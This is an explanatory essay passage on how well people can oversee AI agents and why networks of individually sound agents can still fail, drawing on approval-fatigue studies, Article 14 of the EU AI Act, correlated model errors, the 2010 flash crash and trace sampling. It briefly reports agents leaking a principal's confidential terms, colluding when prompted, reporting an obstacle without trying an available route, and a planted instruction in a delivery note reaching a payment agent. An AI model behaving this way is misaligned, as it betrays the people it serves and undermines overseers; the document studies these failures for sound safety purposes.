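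Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to measure how often people catch dangerous commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

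The decline over a session fits Mackworth's result, but it explains only a small part of the failure. Even early in the session, about five in six testers approved the command. Requiring reviewers to take regular breaks might bring the catch rate back up to 17%, which is still far too low to rely on.

The exact numbers may be unreliable. The testers worked in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own files. If the testers who reached fifty prompts also clicked fastest, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims and notes that the automated check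 missed 11%, but he accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must be matters of taste, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But a plan comes up less often and describes the work in terms the user cares about. An owner who sees "spend £2,000 on olive oil" has a better chance of objecting than one who sees fourteen separate steps.

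### Does using agents erode the skills oversight needs?

Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about the operators of automated industrial plants. When a machine takes over a job, the operator is left to watch it and step in if it fails. But an operator who no longer does the job gets out of practice and loses track of what the plant is doing. The failures the machine cannot handle are also likely to be the difficult ones. Better automation therefore leaves operators less prepared for the rare occasions when they have to step in.

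Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this irony to AI agents. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It rests on several steps:

1. A person who uses an agent usually has to supervise it as well, which means following a long plan, many tool calls and a large amount of text.
2. Under that load, people turn to shortcuts, such as taking fluent writing as a sign of accuracy.
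3. Because the agent now does the work, they get less practice at gathering evidence and judging it for themselves.
4. They therefore become worse at noticing the agent's mistakes.

The evidence for the second step is fairly direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that people took citations in an AI's answer as a sign that the answer was accurate.

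Research on related tasks supports the third step. In one study, people who wrote essays with a language model's help showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and a brain measurement taken during essay writing is a poor indicator of whether someone could later spot a bad order. They also cite studies of skill loss after sustained AI use and developers' own accounts of losing focus while supervising agents.

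The fourth step is mostly an inference if it is taken as a claim about lasting damage. In the 1,053-tester study, people missed dangerous commands within a single session, which doesn't show whether they had lost any skill. A direct test would follow two groups for several months, one supervising agents and one doing the same work by hand. Researchers would then plant the same errors for both groups and compare how many each caught.

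Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals as a signal of success when they evaluate or train a model. If tired supervisors approve anything that reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier still to approve. The mechanism is plausible and resembles the known tendency of models to flatter users who rate them, but it would operate only where developers train on such approvals without checking their quality.

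One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to assess, while an agent acts partway through a plan that the person has to follow as it unfolds. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs might help, but add that people seldom read explanations in detail and that an explanation can lead someone to trust a wrong answer.

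Some of their remedies would suit the shop. The owner could write down a rough quantity before seeing the agent's order. An owner who had written "six" would be very unlikely to miss "forty", because the agent's number would no longer be the starting point. The shop could also occasionally plant an absurd order to test whether anyone catches it. Staff who miss it could take a break, swap tasks or spend a week doing the ordering by hand.

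All of these take up the attention that the shop bought an agent to save, and some users dislike them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how fast employees approve things is also workplace surveillance. A written estimate may make one review much better, but writing two hundred a week is close to doing the ordering without an agent.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Unlike the experiments, which give people a set task, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how closely customers choose to supervise AI agents. It uses two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public service for developers, which covers thousands of customers but shows each call in isolation. The other is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions but sees mainly software work.

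| What Anthropic measured | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves every action automatically | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% among users with around 10 sessions | About 9% among more experienced users |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 67% on highly complex tasks | 87% on the simplest tasks |

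Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving to monitoring, which is probably part of the explanation. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which need more correction, and the product's default settings push beginners towards approval.

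Users also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with danger. The most common reason, given for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate cannot show what share of serious mistakes people caught, because nobody knows how many there were. The tester study could measure a catch rate only because the vendor had planted the errors.

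People were less involved in complex tasks. They were involved in 87% of calls on tasks as simple as editing a line of code, but in 67% on tasks such as writing a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Long tasks have more steps, so approving each one becomes impractical on the tasks where the most can go wrong.

Across the whole sample, 73% of tool calls seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic had Claude classify the calls, and manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower.

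Only 0.8% of the 998,481 calls in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file. Mistakes in trade are harder to undo. One of the fourteen steps in the olive oil order, or about 7%, is a bank transfer.

Anthropic also couldn't tell whether many of the actions were real. A financial trade might have been a simulation, and the company believes many apparent data thefts were security tests. It couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed an agent's work afterwards, so some agents classified as unsupervised may have had a reviewer. The sample is made up of calls, not deployments, so an agent that makes thousands of small edits counts for far more than one that makes a single large payment.

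The February figures are partly out of date because they describe a product that asked for permission by default. In August 2026 Anthropic began making automated checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Whether this makes users safer depends on how well the automated check works, but people clearly check steps less often before they happen.

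### Laws that require human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues list what overseers should be able to do under the Act, including watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, resist automation bias, and override or reverse what the system has done.

These duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). According to the same paper, most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, if it helps keep such a product safe, or if its makers intend it for one of eight listed areas, such as education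 or the administration of justice. An agent that reorders olive oil would probably not be high-risk.

The best case for such a rule holds even if people are bad at approving things. Without a legal duty, a firm that loses money whenever its agents wait has a strong reason to remove the points where a person could step in. Article 14 requires the designer to build in controls before anyone needs them. People also know things the agent doesn't. The shop's owner may know that the street will close for repairs next month, but can act on that only if the system accepts an override. Someone harmed by an automated decision also needs a person with the authority to change it. And since nobody can test an agent in every situation it will meet, some faults will appear only in use.

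In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, disputes whether such rules work. He surveyed 41 policies and compared what they expected of human overseers with research on how people actually use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. The policies also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets its makers and buyers shift blame to the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

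Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all, then show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could review that case before the agency went ahead.

Green's survey is about government algorithms, many of which give one score or recommendation at a time. Reviewing a single score is easier than following an agent through dozens of actions, so the criticism probably applies at least as strongly to agents. It doesn't defeat the whole case for Article 14, because a stop control can be worth requiring even if the person beside it misses most mistakes. But it does undermine the use of that person's presence as evidence that the system is safe. A firm could meet Green's demand by planting known errors and publishing how many its staff caught. A regulator could then use the result, such as 13.6%,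 to judge how much to rely on the arrangement.

### Being able to intervene

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters and doesn't require approving every action. It warns against laws requiring such approval, because they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The evidence on approval fatigue supports this warning. Anthropic's view is also compatible with Article 14, which concerns people's ability to oversee a system and doesn't require them to approve every step.

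It does, however, assume that someone will notice trouble in time. An intervention succeeds only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the damage is hard to undo.

Suppose the restocking agent orders forty cases at ten in the evening and the lorry leaves at six the next morning. The owner has eight hours to cancel the order. If the owner first checks the screen at seven, the lorry will already have left, and a better cancel button wouldn't help because it only makes stopping an order faster, not noticing it. The payment might go through within seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it, so the protection would have to be in place beforehand.

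Something also has to prompt the person to look, and the agent can do this by asking for help. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent is unsure, but an agent that has misread the stock record may be confident that the shop needs forty cases and so not ask. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

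The owner could instead set an alert for any order above twelve cases. The alert takes almost no attention until it goes off, and it would have caught the forty-case order immediately. But someone has to think of the limit in advance and set it high enough that the alert doesn't go off every evening, or the owner will begin to dismiss it like any other prompt.

Intervening also takes skill. Someone who hasn't placed an order by hand for two years may notice that a quantity looks odd and still not know whether to cancel the order, reduce it or leave it alone. This is Bainbridge's problem again, and fewer interruptions could make it worse, because each interruption is a chance to practise.

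Anthropic notes that software is well suited to this kind of supervision because people can test the result before they release it. A shop cannot test a delivery in advance, and the study does not cover networks like the shop's, where one firm may notice a problem that only another can stop.

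## Why sound parts do not guarantee a sound network

More readers, better alerts and faster cancel buttons help people deal with bad steps. The argument's third premise is about failures where every agent passes its own tests and there may be no bad step to find.

This can happen in three ways:

- Agents have mismatched assumptions. Each follows a sensible rule, but the rules don't fit together.
- A cascade occurs, meaning that an error or instruction passes from agent to agent and grows or persists as it goes. If a trade bulletin wrongly reports a shortage of olive oil, each agent that repeats the report may be passing on exactly what it received.
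- A common-cause failure occurs, meaning that many systems fail together because they share a flaw, a model or a supplier. The shop might keep a second agent as a backup, only to find that both misread the same stock record.

### Rules that do not fit together

The double order of olive oil happened because the agents assumed different things about what a resent order means. One could object that one of these agents must have been unsound. A well-known fix is to put the original order number on the resent message and have the supplier ignore duplicates.

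But the resend rule works well with a supplier that ignores duplicates. Its safety depends on the other firm's agent, whose rules A2A keeps hidden, so the shop cannot tell whether the rule is safe by testing only its own agent. Sound parts would guarantee a sound network if every firm stated what it assumed about the others and the others met those assumptions, but firms that trade with strangers rarely have such a complete set of promises.

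Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of failure more exactly in *EAIR*. In their main example, a customer contacts a company several times, and different service agents each issue a credit. Suppose each agent may give up to £50 and the company's cap is £100 per customer. Three credits of £40 are each allowed, but their £120 total exceeds the cap.

Ma and colleagues write the company's requirement as φ(τ, K), where τ is the record of the whole run and K is the relevant background, such as policies and permissions. φ is 1 if the requirement holds and 0 if it fails. A reviewer who sees only the third £40 credit cannot work out this value, because it also depends on the other two. Ma and colleagues separately record whether the agents completed the task, which they did in this example.

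A company can prevent this by making all its agents consult one running total, but that remedy is harder to impose between companies. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The supplier can rewrite the rules for its five invoice agents, but it can only ask the shop to change how the restocking agent resends orders.

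### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Another way to classify failures is by the agents' goals. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it together.
- Conflict occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. The shop might accept a Friday delivery in return for a discount, and the carrier might have a half-empty lorry on Friday, but neither agent mentions it.
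- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Two suppliers' agents might both stop undercutting each other, so that every quote looks normal and every shop pays too much.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with a driving test. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and another to pull left, following Indian practice. Either convention works if everybody follows it, but the specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 for the original models. The result shows that training can suit each agent to its own setting and still make a mixed group worse. It does not show how often such clashes occur, because the researchers created this one on purpose and the models are now old.

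They also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The table applies each one to the olive oil trade.

| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to misunderstanding or deception | The sales agent exaggerates a shortage |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes the whole group's behaviour | Hundreds of shops adopt one price feed, so one error reaches them all |
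| Selection pressures | Training or customers' choices favour harmful behaviour | Shops keep the agents that get the best prices, including those that bluff |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Agents stockpile oil because other agents are stockpiling it |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, so they miss good deals | The supplier won't reserve stock because the shop's agent can cancel freely |
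| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into something with new abilities or goals | One agent knows customers' addresses and another their holiday dates, so together they can find empty homes |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new routes for attackers | An instruction hidden in a delivery note reaches the payment agent |

### The reliability of a long chain

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step works 99% of the time, the failures are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of success is

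0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

The fourteen-step olive oil order would succeed about 87% of the time. For the 100-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.99% of the time. A firm that tests its own step and finds it 99% reliable therefore knows little about how reliable the whole task is.

The result depends heavily on whether the steps fail independently. Suppose each of the 100 steps fails on one task in a hundred. If they all fail on the same task, the other 99 tasks succeed, but if each fails on a different task, none do. Failures that happen together therefore make a chain more reliable, although they make a backup less useful. The calculation also assumes that nobody catches and repairs a failed step, which is often too pessimistic.

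### When a fault dies out and when it spreads

The chain calculation covers a single task, but a fault can also spread to other tasks and firms. Suppose each agent that accepts a faulty message sends it to k agents that haven't seen it, and each of those accepts it with probability p. On average, each agent that accepts the message then causes kp others to accept it.

Take a false report that a supplier is going bankrupt, which each believing agent sends to five others:

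- If p is 0.1, then kp is 0.5. The first agent leads to half an agent on average, then a quarter, then an eighth. The expected total, including the first, is 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 agents, and the report dies out.
- If p is 0.4, then kp is 2. The average number of new believers doubles each round and reaches 1,024 in the tenth. The report can still die out early, with a probability of about 11%, but otherwise it keeps growing until it runs short of agents that haven't heard it.

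An agent that treats 40% of plausible false reports as true might look acceptable when tested alone, because each mistake then produces one wrong answer. Its effect in the network depends on how many other agents rely on it, which that test does not measure.

In real networks, unlike in this model, an agent may hear the same report from several others and treat them as independent witnesses, even though they all got it from the same place. Ma and colleagues include this false corroboration among their thirteen interaction risks. It would raise p as the report spreads, so a fault that starts below the threshold could later cross it.

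### How a shared flaw defeats a backup

The usual remedy for an unreliable part is to add a second one. If two systems each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million uses.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After each program had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and checked the results against a trusted reference program.

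Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes in geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The angle is 0 degrees if that point is at an end and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. They had not copied each other, but the case was easy to miss.

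Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one fairly small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. But Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and found the same pattern. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the initial tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had ruled out ambiguity as the source of the shared mistakes in their experiment, so a specification that seems clear to its writers can still mislead several readers in the same way.

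Testing cannot establish that programs fail independently where people most need them to. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 10 billion uses. Confirming that rate would take tens of billions of tests. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software requires.

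### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Since most widely used agents depend on a few families of models, a flaw in one family could affect many firms at once. Using several families protects a firm only if the families make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers that 71 models gave to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Part of the difference must arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

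Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that use models to choose which applicants to interview. Each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly selected model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, and accurate employers would agree about them too. It is more troubling when all the models misjudge a suitable applicant, because applying elsewhere no longer provides an independent assessment.

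The same problem affects panels of models that vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The best single judge managed 71.8%. The reference answers came from majority votes among 100 people, who often disagreed, so some "errors" may be reasonable minority views.

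For a shop that wants one model to check another, the important number is how often both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express it as

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and r is the correlation between the errors. If each checker wrongly accepts 10% of false claims, independence would leave 1% undetected. With a correlation of 0.36, which is what Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families using one method of reading the models' internal states, the figure is 4.2%. With the 0.26 they measured across families, it is 3.3%.

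The benefit was even less dependable in their data. By that method, shared errors fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, but by another they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker from a different family may make more errors of its own, which can cancel the gain from diversity. The checker's accuracy should therefore matter more to the shop than which company made it.

### Agent teams with private information

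Trade between firms is very different from answering questions with one correct answer. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) studies a setting much closer to the olive oil order. Each agent had its own isolated workspace with private documents, tools and credentials. Agents could communicate only by messages, and none could complete the task alone.

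The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records, security incidents, sales and contract negotiations. In some scenarios the agents' principals had the same interests, and in others their interests partly or completely conflicted. The researchers compared what each agent told the others with what had actually happened in its workspace. They identified 20 kinds of failure in four categories:

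- Discovery and delegation failures occur when an agent doesn't contact the one that has what it needs, or hands work over badly. Agents mostly contacted others when the wording of the task pointed them to missing documents, even though a directory of agents was always available.
- Grounding and consistency failures occur when agents work from different versions of the facts or file records that disagree. One agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided" when another agent in the directory had it.
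- Verification failures occur when an agent accepts a claim without checking it, or notices a contradiction and doesn't act on it.
- Conduct and fidelity failures occur when an agent acts against its principal's interests or breaks the rules, for example by revealing a buyer's spending limits to a seller.

The verification results are most relevant to the third premise. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but the researchers found no case in which one went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one run, the only agent with web access found its usual browsing tool blocked and reported that it could not get online. It never tried a second route that an agent in another run used successfully, and the team scored zero.

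Agents also sometimes noticed a problem but still failed to resolve it correctly. In a dispute over a parcel, a payment platform's agent saw that the buyer and seller had given different tracking numbers. It refused to pay the seller, but it believed the seller's false statement about the delivery address and so refused to refund the buyer.

A successful result could also hide a failure. In one contract dispute, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the outcome, although the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about who caused the fault. In 73 of 175 valid agreements from another set of negotiations, the parties' written terms matched, but they missed gains they could have shared.

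Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that, without checks built into the procedure, such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member. The chain calculation suggests that it can be even less reliable, since several fairly reliable agents can each contribute a failure. The study shows which failures occur but is not meant to measure how often they do. The researchers used software to label most of the runs. They also couldn't fully separate a model's effect from that of its harness, because each harness worked only with compatible models.

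### Complexity, tight coupling and the 2010 flash crash

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful its operators are. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if events follow one another quickly, with little room to pause or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetable error rarely becomes a disaster. A dam is tightly coupled, but people understand fairly well how it can fail.

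The stock market had both properties on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The American market regulators' joint report gives this account:

1. A fund company used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them, often to one another.
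3. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. Other automated traders reacted to the strange prices by withdrawing, which left few buyers. Some shares briefly traded for a penny.
5. The futures exchange's own safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and then began to recover.

Selling in proportion to volume is normally cautious, because it stops a large order from swamping a quiet market. The rule depends on high volume meaning many willing buyers, which stopped being true when trading firms passed the same contracts back and forth. Withdrawing from a market with bizarre prices is also sensible for any one firm. Hammond and colleagues therefore cite the crash as an example of both network effects and destabilising dynamics.

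The regulators' account is incomplete. The exchange disputed the importance of the fund's order, and in 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included fake orders on the day of the crash. Still, the effect of the pause fits Perrow's theory well. Five seconds was too short for people to understand what was happening, but it loosened the coupling enough for buyers to return.

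In the olive oil order, the overnight wait for the lorry provides some slack. If the firms switched to instant dispatch, the delivery would become as tightly coupled as the payment. Perrow also warned that safety devices can add complexity. The double order is a small example, because the shop's agent sent orders again only to protect against lost messages.

### The outages of November 2026

Failures that happen close together do not necessarily share a cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that technical problems affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency in November 2026. Conspiracy theories spread on social media, but the US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The outages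 appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and malfunctions.

Random events cluster more often than people expect. If newsworthy outages occurred independently at an average of two a week, about one week in nineteen would have five or more, which is two or three such weeks a year. News coverage can make a cluster look larger, because after the first few outages reporters cover faults they would otherwise have ignored.

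Investigators would have better evidence of a common cause if all the failed systems used the same component, that component had a fault shortly before the failures, and similar systems without it kept working. If the restocking agent and the carrier's agent both stopped one evening, investigators could check whether provider A's other customers lost service while provider B's did not. An early official statement that nobody has found a link is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

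The outages may also have been more loosely connected. AI tools are finding many software vulnerabilities, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that rushing to patch them can itself cause glitches. Organisations under the same pressure could then have more outages at around the same time, even if they share no software. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, calls the absence of attackers "the scary part". If ordinary maintenance caused the outages, there is no attacker to stop, and organisations cannot simply give up maintenance.

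### When networks correct their own errors

The third premise is that sound parts do not guarantee a sound network, so a single counterexample like the double order is enough to support it. It doesn't follow that networks usually make things worse, and they often correct errors through redundancy, competition and cross-checking.

Redundancy can help even when failures are correlated. Ron and colleagues grouped their 48 programs into every possible set of three and took the majority vote in each set. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 sets never failed. These figures compare voting with the average program, so someone who knew which program was best might have gained nothing from voting.

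Voting among models cannot help on questions that all of them get wrong. If these make up a fraction β of the questions, no method that selects one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured β for 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted. That was only 17 problems, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of them. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single model, and that the gains came from models that failed on different questions.

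Competition works when a buyer can recognise a better offer and the sellers do not coordinate. In the auctions run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, the rules gave the item to the highest authorised bid, so agents gained nothing from deception. Some models colluded in market scenarios when the researchers prompted them to, but none did so unprompted. A shop that compares three quotes for olive oil gets little protection if all three suppliers rely on the same mistaken price feed.

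Cross-checking can make a long chain of steps much more reliable. Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of failures and the agent then repeats the step correctly. The failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. An imperfect check can also stop a cascade. In the example with kp equal to 2, rejecting 60% of the false reports that agents would have believed reduces kp to 0.8, so the report stops spreading after reaching five agents on average.

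These benefits depend on the check being carried out. In the study of agent teams, software built into the procedure caught errors that the agents didn't look for, such as a mismatch between two sets of numbers. The check also needs evidence that doesn't share the original flaw, and there must be enough time to act on the result. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their outputs differed. This response worked because stopping a train is usually safe, but it gave no protection if both programs made the same mistake.

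The shop could similarly hold any order that doesn't match its till receipts. If the till shows six cases sold in a month, an order for forty would wait until the owner checked it. This comparison doesn't need a second model, and a misreading by the restocking agent wouldn't affect the receipts. The check would be much weaker if the stock record and the till took their figures from the same faulty barcode scanner.

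## Learning from records and samples

Comparing an order with the till receipts works because somebody thought of that check in advance. To find faults that nobody expected, people have to study what the network does. They can't inspect all of it, so they rely on probing, which means learning how a network behaves from samples, tests or simulations. In one kind of probing, people don't interfere with the network. They keep records of its ordinary work, read some of them, and return to them when something goes wrong.

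### How a trace is built

A record is much more useful if it shows which other records belong with it. Engineers faced this problem with websites long before AI agents, because one click can start work on dozens of machines. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the web's main standards body, defines a common format for the solution:

1. The program that starts a task creates a random identifier for the whole trace and sends it with every request.
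2. Each program that does part of the work records its step, with the time, and gives that step an identifier of its own.
3. When that program makes a request to another, it passes on the trace identifier unchanged, along with the identifier of its own step. The receiver records that step as the parent of its own.

Only the identifiers travel with the request. Each program stores its records separately, and someone assembles them into a trace later. Part of the olive oil order's trace might look like this, with short numbers in place of the real identifiers:

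| Step | Identifier | Parent | Time | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | 06 | 05 | 22:00:04 | Shop |
| Ask for a delivery slot | 07 | 06 | 22:00:05 | Supplier |
| Read the lorry schedule | 08 | 07 | 22:00:06 | Carrier |
| Request payment | 11 | 06 | 22:00:09 | Supplier |
| Check the authorisation | 12 | 11 | 22:00:10 | Payment company |

The parent column shows that the shop's acceptance triggered both the delivery request and the payment request. An investigator who had only the times might have guessed that the booking triggered the payment.

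The same format works for agents. The Model Context Protocol project has set standard names for these identifiers in tool calls, because software that used different names would break the trace. A trace can show that the restocking agent read the stock record before it ordered forty cases, but not that the number forty came from that record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore combines traces with older methods of recording how one piece of information derives from another.

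### Where the trace breaks

The olive oil trace is most likely to break when the restocking agent's message reaches the supplier. The supplier's software can continue the shop's trace, or it can discard the identifier and start a new one.

A firm has good reasons to start a new trace rather than continue an existing one. W3C warns that a malicious caller could forge identifiers to make the firm's records unusable, or run up its bill by marking every request for recording. An identifier also lets the receiver link requests from the same job, which may reveal something about the caller. Under the W3C standard, firms may restart traces but should do so as rarely as they can.

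After a restart, the shop's trace ends when it accepts the offer, and the supplier's begins with an incoming order. Neither firm's records look incomplete. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a paper on accounting for what agents cost to run, describes A2A exchanges and MCP tool calls as boundaries that trace information has to cross intact. It also notes that the conventions for recording agents' steps in OpenTelemetry, an open tracing project, are still officially in development.

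Without a common identifier, investigators have to match records by time, amount or name. *ExecWeave* (2026), which describes a system for linking such records, treats these matches as weaker evidence than an exact shared identifier. A payment is easy to match if the supplier took only one order for forty cases that evening, but if it took thirty similar orders, the payment could belong to any of them.

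An unbroken trace can also fail to show that a related trace exists. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for managing agents, notes that one delegated job can produce several traces. In the double order, the restocking agent might start a new trace when it resends its message. Each trace would then contain one normal order for forty cases. To connect them, the shop would have to record that both came from a single decision to restock.

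### How many messages someone has to read

Even if the four firms share their records, there may be too many to read. The obvious answer is to read a random sample. If a fraction p of messages is harmful, the chance that a sample of n messages contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one message in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 messages has only about a 1% chance of including one. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 300,000 messages (3/p, where p is the fraction of messages that are harmful). Reading them at half a minute each would take one person 2,500 hours.

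The size of the network hardly affects the sample size needed. A network that sends a billion messages a day doesn't need a larger sample than one that sends a hundred million, if the same fraction of messages is harmful.

However, readers may not recognise a harmful message when they see one. If a fraction p of messages are harmful and readers recognise a fraction c of those they see, they need to read about 3/(pc) messages for a 95% chance of catching one. The testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If readers recognised harmful messages at the same rate, and one message in 100,000 were harmful, they would need to read about 2.2 million messages.

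Sampling works much better for common faults. If 5% of orders contain a wrong delivery date, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 50 of them, and the estimated rate will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. A shop could learn from such a sample that its supplier's agent often gets delivery dates wrong, but would have almost no chance of finding a rare but ruinous payment.

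### Why investigators sample whole traces

Some harm is visible only when someone reads two messages together, such as the original olive oil order and its repeat. If a firm keeps each message with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, it keeps both of them

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of the time.

If it keeps 1% of whole traces instead, it has both messages 1% of the time, provided they are in the same trace. The number of messages to read is about the same, but the chance of seeing the harmful pair is a hundred times higher.

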